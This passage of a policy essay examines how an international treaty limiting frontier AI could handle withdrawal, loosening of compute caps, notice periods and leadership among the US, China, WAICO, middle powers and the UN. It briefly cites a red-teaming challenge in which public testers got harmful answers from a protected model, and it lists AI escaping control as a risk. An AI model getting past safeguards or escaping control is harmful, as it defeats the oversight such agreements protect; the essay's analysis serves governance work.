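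The chip restrictions look strong as long as a project needs many new chips and skilled people. Outsiders would keep the chips they already had, and MIRI accepts that research outside the coalition could gradually reduce the number of chips a project needs. It still thinks a state with little computing power would take many years to erase the coalition's advantage. That estimate seems less reliable if AI systems do the research, because an outsider with a stolen or openly published model would need fewer emigrant researchers, and arrest warrants would be less of an obstacle.

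MIRI also concedes that a pause that doesn't cover the whole world can't eliminate the danger. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has nearly universal membership, yet India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside it and acquired nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues consider even one such failure unacceptable for superintelligence, so their agreement relies heavily on the power to act against countries that don't join.

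### How states leave

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has no end date. A member could withdraw if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, a condition common in arms treaties. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. After it left, the other members could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. A departing state would lose most of its AI industry and gain very little freedom, so a government that wanted to leave might prefer to cheat in secret or refuse to cooperate.

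North Korea's exit from the NPT shows how a state can exploit a notice period. The treaty requires three months' notice, although Finke says six. North Korea announced its withdrawal in March 1993 and suspended it in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it withdrew again, blaming American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency. It claimed it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had already served the rest in 1993. The United States and many others don't recognise the withdrawal and consider North Korea still bound by the treaty, but it tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

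Finke surveys this and other treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. Their exit rules vary a great deal:

- The Washington Naval Treaty let a member end the whole agreement after about 14 years, with two years' notice and no reason. Japan gave notice in 1934.
- The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had no time limit but allowed withdrawal for extraordinary events. The United States left in 2002, citing threats from terrorists and hostile states.
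- The Paris Agreement on climate change requires a year's notice. The United States has used this clause twice.
- The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons also requires a year's notice, and a state at war can't leave until the war is over. Nobody has tried.

None of the treaties in the survey specifies the conditions under which its limits would become unnecessary. An AI agreement needs to specify them more than most treaties do, because many supporters want its limits to last only until developers can proceed safely.

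### When to relax the limits

Finke calls a condition for loosening the limits a relaxation condition. In the compute-cap agreement he assumes, meeting the condition would raise the cap, and further increases could eventually make the cap meaningless. He judges possible conditions by four criteria, ranked in this order: accuracy, sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. A condition is accurate if it tracks whether the danger has really fallen, even when companies try to satisfy it only on paper or opponents of loosening the limits try to keep them in place. It should also leave states enough sovereignty, let everyone tell whether it has been met, and preferably have worked in earlier treaties. He rates the options as follows.

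| Option | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
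| Conditions chosen later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

A fixed term for the limits is simple, but its end date doesn't depend on whether AI is safe. Companies that expected the limits to end could spend the term preparing to expand suddenly. An absence of AI incidents is weak evidence that lifting the limits is safe, because less capable models may be harmless when stronger ones would not be, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an incident. A global AI project would reduce competition, but if the limits could be relaxed only once it was in place, any state whose participation was essential could block that by staying out.

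Progress in safety is the criterion closest to the purpose of the limits. The members could appoint a council of experts to judge it, but they would first have to decide what to ask. If the experts were asked to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years, governments might reject the answer because they worried more about unemployment, or were willing to take more or less risk. Narrower questions would leave less to the experts' discretion. For example, the members could ask whether anyone can prove that a capable model will not produce certain harmful outputs, or whether researchers can explain its outputs in terms of concepts people understand.

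A practical test could be to pay people to try to make a model misbehave. In an experiment that Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If an agreement had used the first result as its condition for loosening limits, it would have loosened them too soon.

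Since nobody can write a reliable safety condition yet, Finke recommends an agreement that lasts five years. The members would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree on them within the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Finke models this on the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which states agreed to study damage to the ozone layer and left binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Because AI moves faster than ozone depletion, Finke would impose the limits at once and postpone only the decision on how to relax them.

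Under Finke's plan, a state could end the limits by rejecting every proposed condition and then refusing an extension. The draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date, so its limits would continue unless the Executive Council agreed to change them, and either the United States or China could block a change. Someone who thinks premature development could cause extinction would prefer limits that continue by default, but many governments would sign only if the limits expired by default.

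Five years is also a long time to keep a cap fixed, because better algorithms weaken it every year. Unless the agreement lowers the cap or limits research, the cap might restrict so little by the end that relaxing it would change little.

### Four months' notice when AI does the research

Finke would let a member withdraw for extraordinary events with four months' notice. In his example, a state outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and starts to build a data centre for them. Members should have time to leave the agreement and stay ahead of that state before the data centre is finished. The fastest planned gigawatt data centre will take 12 months to build, but one frontier facility took only about four. Four months is short but not unusual, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements. If no outsider had a realistic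 chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would not include any right to withdraw.

Finke's calculation assumes a cap as large as one data centre's share of a current frontier training run. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the outsider would need only about a thousand H100s for a month, and these could fit in an existing building. Finke acknowledges that construction could be faster if the agreement restricted smaller sites.

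Automated research creates a more basic problem, because an outsider could improve its algorithms without building anything. If AI systems tripled the pace of progress, the outsider could make as much progress in four months as it would now make in a year. A four-month notice period could then be much too long for a member trying to keep up. Limiting the outsider to what is now four months of progress would require a notice period of about 40 days.

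Four months' notice could be too short for the members that stay. Finke's plan doesn't require a departing state to give up its chips. That state's agents could spend the notice period preparing experiments and designing a large training run, then start the run the day the limits stopped applying. The other members would have four months to negotiate, agree on sanctions or secure the chips, a task for which Scher and colleagues allow 12 months.

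No single notice period solves both problems. Members could instead agree in advance to raise the cap for everyone within days if an outsider was about to overtake them. They could then respond without leaving, and inspections would continue. The notice period for leaving could be longer, and a departing state's chip licences could expire when it left, if the technology to do this existed. But raising the cap would restart part of the race, and members would have to agree quickly on how close the outsider was, probably from incomplete intelligence.

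## Which states should lead

A government has to propose a rule that lets members raise a cap within days, and other governments have to trust the proposal. People who argue about which state should "lead" use the word in three senses. A country may be ahead in the technology, as the United States is by six to eight months. It may convene the negotiations, choosing who attends and often writing the first draft. Or it may be able to enforce a rule because it controls something other countries need, such as chips or access to a large market.

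Different countries can propose a treaty, draft it and chair the talks. Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons, proposed a treaty against their spread at the United Nations in 1958, and the General Assembly backed the idea in 1961. The United States and the Soviet Union then did most of the drafting and submitted identical texts in August 1967. Both had nuclear weapons and could put pressure on allies that wanted their own. Countries without nuclear weapons still won changes, including a promise that the nuclear powers would pursue disarmament. The American lead in AI therefore doesn't settle who should chair talks on an AI agreement.

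### What the two governments say about slowing down

Recent statements from Washington and Beijing discuss the risks of AI but don't propose slower development. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", and his adviser David Sacks has rejected limits on AI. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release but expressly rules out mandatory licensing, as Tanner and colleagues report. The American government did restrict the deployment of Claude Mythos because of the model's hacking ability, according to IFP, so it seems more willing to restrict individual models than to accept a general limit.

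Xi says that AI must stay under human control, but he also objects to American restrictions. In a July speech he warned against "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* interprets as a rebuke of American policy. La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports that he also openly criticised export controls on advanced chips in that speech.

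China might still gain from a slowdown, because it is behind and could catch up if only the leading country had to slow down. But a cap that froze both countries at their current levels would keep China in second place. Beijing's general remarks about safety are therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a specific proposal.

### American leadership

The case for American leadership rests mainly on the power to enforce. Congress could regulate OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI without asking any foreign government. The United States can also use its position in the chip supply chain to influence developers elsewhere, to a degree no other country can match. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule on data centres anywhere in the world that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies. The rule can apply even to chips already installed in a foreign data centre,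 if the owner starts using them for such customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

One objection is that the United States would write rules to suit its own companies. It could set a threshold just above what American developers already planned to do. Other countries have some reason to suspect this, because the United States and 34 other nations signed a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI at a Washington summit in June. Supporters can answer that every country with a frontier developer has this conflict of interest. They can add that strict common rules would help American companies that already want to be careful, because their competitors would have to be careful too.

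American commitments may also not outlast a presidency. In January 2025 Joe Biden's administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of chip licences. Trump's administration never enforced it and formally rescinded it in a November rule. Trump also revoked Biden's order requiring developers to report large training runs. Other governments would have good reason to doubt a promise that rested only on an executive order.

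A treaty approved by two-thirds of the Senate, with a law to put it into effect, would be harder to undo, but it still wouldn't be permanent. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, and George W. Bush later withdrew from it without a Senate vote, though he had to give Russia six months' notice.

The most serious objection is that a government opposed to limits won't use its powers to impose them. Supporters reply that governments change their minds, especially after an accident. But IFP notes that statements from OpenAI and Anthropic leaders point to full automation of AI research by 2028, and Trump's term runs until January 2029, so waiting for a new president could take too long.

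### Widening the lead before negotiating

IFP wants the United States to increase its lead so that it has more time to manage automated research and more leverage in negotiations. IFP still wants preparatory talks with China to start now, but it leaves open whether the two countries will ever need binding limits.

| Step | Claimed effect on the American lead |
|---|---|
| Today's controls, with about 10 times China's compute | About 8 months |
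| Tighter controls, with well over 100 times China's compute | Several more months |
| Less distillation of American models | About 7 more months, by an American industry estimate |
| Best case for all policies | More than 2 years |

A simple assumption gives roughly the best-case figure. If each tenfold advantage in compute is worth eight months, a hundredfold advantage is worth 16:

16 + 7 = 23 months

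The two gains may overlap, however. IFP argues that Chinese companies with less compute would also benefit less from distillation, so the gain from chip controls could already include some of the seven months. The industry estimate also comes from companies that want the government to stop their rivals from copying them.

A lead measured in months also depends on how fast the follower moves. If a Chinese company stole a model that could do AI research and used it to progress three times as fast as today, it could make 24 months of progress in eight months while the Americans paused. IFP accepts that theft could quickly erase the lead and wants much better protection for model weights.

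The proposed controls would close several gaps. IFP calculates that the United States and its allies can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, yet the United States has only about ten times as much available. IFP attributes this smaller lead to approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, smuggling, foreign factories that may be supplying Chinese buyers who hide their identities, and cloud services. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's most advanced chips, which it rented in Thailand.

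The November rule addresses cloud services by requiring a licence for any data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing power, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, again with exceptions.

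The threshold limits large training runs much more than research. At 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s deliver:

750 × 4 × 10^14 = 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second

A Chinese company could rent enough chips to run one experiment of 10^21 FLOP in just under an hour, or roughly 9,500 a year, without its supplier needing a licence under the data-centre rule. That would be enough for a substantial research programme, although the controls would still make it harder to test the best ideas at full scale.

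Chip controls could also make China less willing to negotiate. If China believes the United States wants a permanent advantage, it would have little reason to open its laboratories to American inspectors. It may also refuse to declare smuggled chips, which would leave inspectors with more hidden hardware to find. If the lead grew to two years, the United States might see less need for an agreement, so China could reasonably doubt the promise to negotiate later.

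The November rule offers a limited test of this objection. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and Bessent announced an understanding on military AI the next day. Chip controls evidently don't prevent all cooperation. But that understanding concerns the use of AI and doesn't require China to admit inspectors, so China might still refuse a more demanding agreement because of the controls.

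Supporters could reply that the United States can relax controls in exchange for inspections. The Treasury and the National Security Council together directed the writing of the rule, and the Treasury's head leads the AI talks with China, which could make such a bargain easier to arrange. However, IFP also wants Congress to write the main chip restrictions into law, and a president can't easily trade away what a law requires. The administration is also divided over chip sales, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026), so China could not be sure which officials would prevail.

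### A joint American and Chinese agreement

The draft by Scher and colleagues makes the United States and China its founding members, since they have the leading developers and most of the computing power. Each could accept limits only if the other did too. Together they could put far more pressure on a third country than either could alone.

Countries outside the founding group could see the agreement as a way to keep them behind. They would share the danger from AI but have no vote on the limits unless the founders gave them one. India stayed out of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because the treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while denying them to everyone else.

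The founders would also need other countries' help from the start. IFP points out that American and Chinese developers use large amounts of compute abroad. If Moonshot did train Kimi K3 in Thailand, inspectors from the two founding countries could have checked the run only with Thailand's permission. The founders would need similar permission wherever their companies rented chips.

The founders could reduce other countries' resentment by giving host countries votes on inspections in their territory and by publishing conditions for full membership. The two governments' own reluctance would be harder to overcome. To reach a joint agreement, both would have to believe that racing is dangerous enough to justify limits, and their public statements don't yet show that either does.

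### China as convener

China has already created an organisation that could host negotiations, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China proposed it on 26 July 2025, and CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, presented the plan as a response to developing countries that want to close the digital divide. The founding agreement says WAICO should make AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

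WAICO grew from 29 signatories in July to 38 founding members by 9 November. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China was the first to ratify the agreement, and its foreign ministry spokesman said on 9 November that it was still working to get the organisation running, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported. Russia followed on 18 November, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti. The Russian business site Klerk.ru says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for Russia's own decree and may have confused the two.

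The spokesman said WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) also lists wider access to AI technology among WAICO's objectives. None of these aims includes capping models or inspecting developers. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that Iran asked for such a department, and for affordable access to chips and models, at WAICO's first summit in Beijing. Members that joined to gain access to AI may not welcome an agreement that limits its development.

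The strongest argument for China as convener is that it can bring in countries that distrust the United States. If an agreement left out Russia and Iran, developers could move their chips there. Joining a Chinese-led group also doesn't prevent a country from joining an American-led one. Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and the American-led Pax Silica.

But no G7 or EU country had joined when The Business Times published its article, and the United States remains outside. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization* reported that China's ambassador in Washington had invited the US to join. Beijing has also invited the European Commission, according to the Azerbaijani outlet Zerkalo, which relays a Brussels report based on unnamed sources. An American government that distrusts international regulation is unlikely to send inspectors' reports to an organisation in Shanghai.

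China could instead convene talks through the UN, which already includes the United States. That would avoid the problem of China owning the forum. But the UN's Global Dialogue has only one session left, and China would have to persuade governments that care most about access to AI to spend part of that session on inspections.

### Middle powers and the UN

Other countries have started to propose their own rules, such as Britain's Manchester compact and France's plan to tie market access to the Paris principles. UN secretary-general António Guterres has argued that a handful of countries can't govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". These proposals share the premise that countries exposed to the danger should help decide how to limit it.

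They differ in what they could offer or withhold:

- Britain can offer expertise in testing, though a tester needs permission to see an unreleased model.
- The EU and other large markets could refuse market access to companies that don't admit evaluators. This would put more pressure on American developers with many European customers than on a Chinese developer that sells mainly at home.
- The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could withhold chip-making equipment, chips or memory. They would risk retaliation from Washington or Beijing, and existing chips would keep working.
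- Countries that host data centres could make access for inspectors a condition of operating there. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use.

Malaysia's plan is the most directly useful of these to an agreement, because such records could help inspectors trace chips outside the United States and China. But it would help little in checking a laboratory in California or Beijing. A company could also move the work it runs on rented chips to a country with fewer requirements, so the countries hosting these chips would have to act together.

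The best objection to middle-power leadership is that these countries can't force the United States or China to comply. Many also depend on the United States for security and technology. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June, which may make them look less neutral to China. Malaysia and Singapore face the new American licence requirements, so they have a strong reason not to provoke further restrictions.

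Supporters can reply that middle powers need only make cooperation easier. They could prepare a draft, train inspectors and test equipment before the United States and China are ready to sign. IFP recommends that countries with national AI testing institutes work together on guidelines and verification, and include China's institute. That work would give the two countries something to adopt after a serious accident, when they might have only months to negotiate.

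The UN has the widest membership, but large meetings are poorly suited to settling technical details that depend on secret information. In a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, participants saw the Geneva meeting as a real chance for developing countries to influence AI governance, though some also found it abstract and worried about the coming change in UN leadership. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, before the second Global Dialogue session the following May. The UN could still endorse an agreement written by a smaller group, as it endorsed the Irish proposal on nuclear weapons.

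### Who could enter laboratories in both countries

Checking automated research would require access to a laboratory's code, records and staff, as well as its finished models. The table shows whether each candidate state could obtain that access.

| Leader | American laboratories | Chinese laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| United States now | Yes, if Congress required it | Only if Beijing agreed |
| United States with a wider lead | Yes, if Congress required it | Perhaps in exchange for fewer chip controls |
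| United States and China together | Yes, if both agreed to inspections | Yes, if both agreed to inspections |
| China through WAICO | Only if Washington agreed | Yes, if Beijing ordered it |
| Middle powers or the UN | By invitation, or as a condition of market access | By invitation |

No state's position gives it this access today. Even American officials see some models before release only under a voluntary arrangement, which doesn't entitle them to examine the research. Anthropic plans to admit outside evaluators, but that is the company's own decision and doesn't cover any Chinese laboratory.

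Only a joint agreement could give inspectors access to laboratories in both the United States and China, because neither country can order the other to open them. The inspectors could come from other countries. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends international teams to chemical sites in both countries, and a government can reject individual inspectors before a visit. An AI inspectorate could adopt the same rule so that governments could reject people with links to a competitor. Nuclear inspections are a less encouraging precedent, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires them in countries without nuclear weapons, while the United States and China choose which of their own sites to offer.

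Middle powers could therefore supply the staff and the UN could supply the legal framework, but the United States and China would have to grant the access. Of the five positions, joint leadership meets this test best, provided it lets others do the inspecting. The United States and China would probably each ask for safeguards against spying by the other.

American law would need particular attention. The law Congress passed to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and it barred inspectors from sending samples to foreign laboratories. If the law implementing an AI agreement had the same exception, a president could keep inspectors out of the most important laboratories. Congress also did not pass the chemical weapons law until October 1998, 18 months after the convention took effect. Anthropic estimates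 that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four months. At that rate, it would grow about 23-fold during a delay that long.
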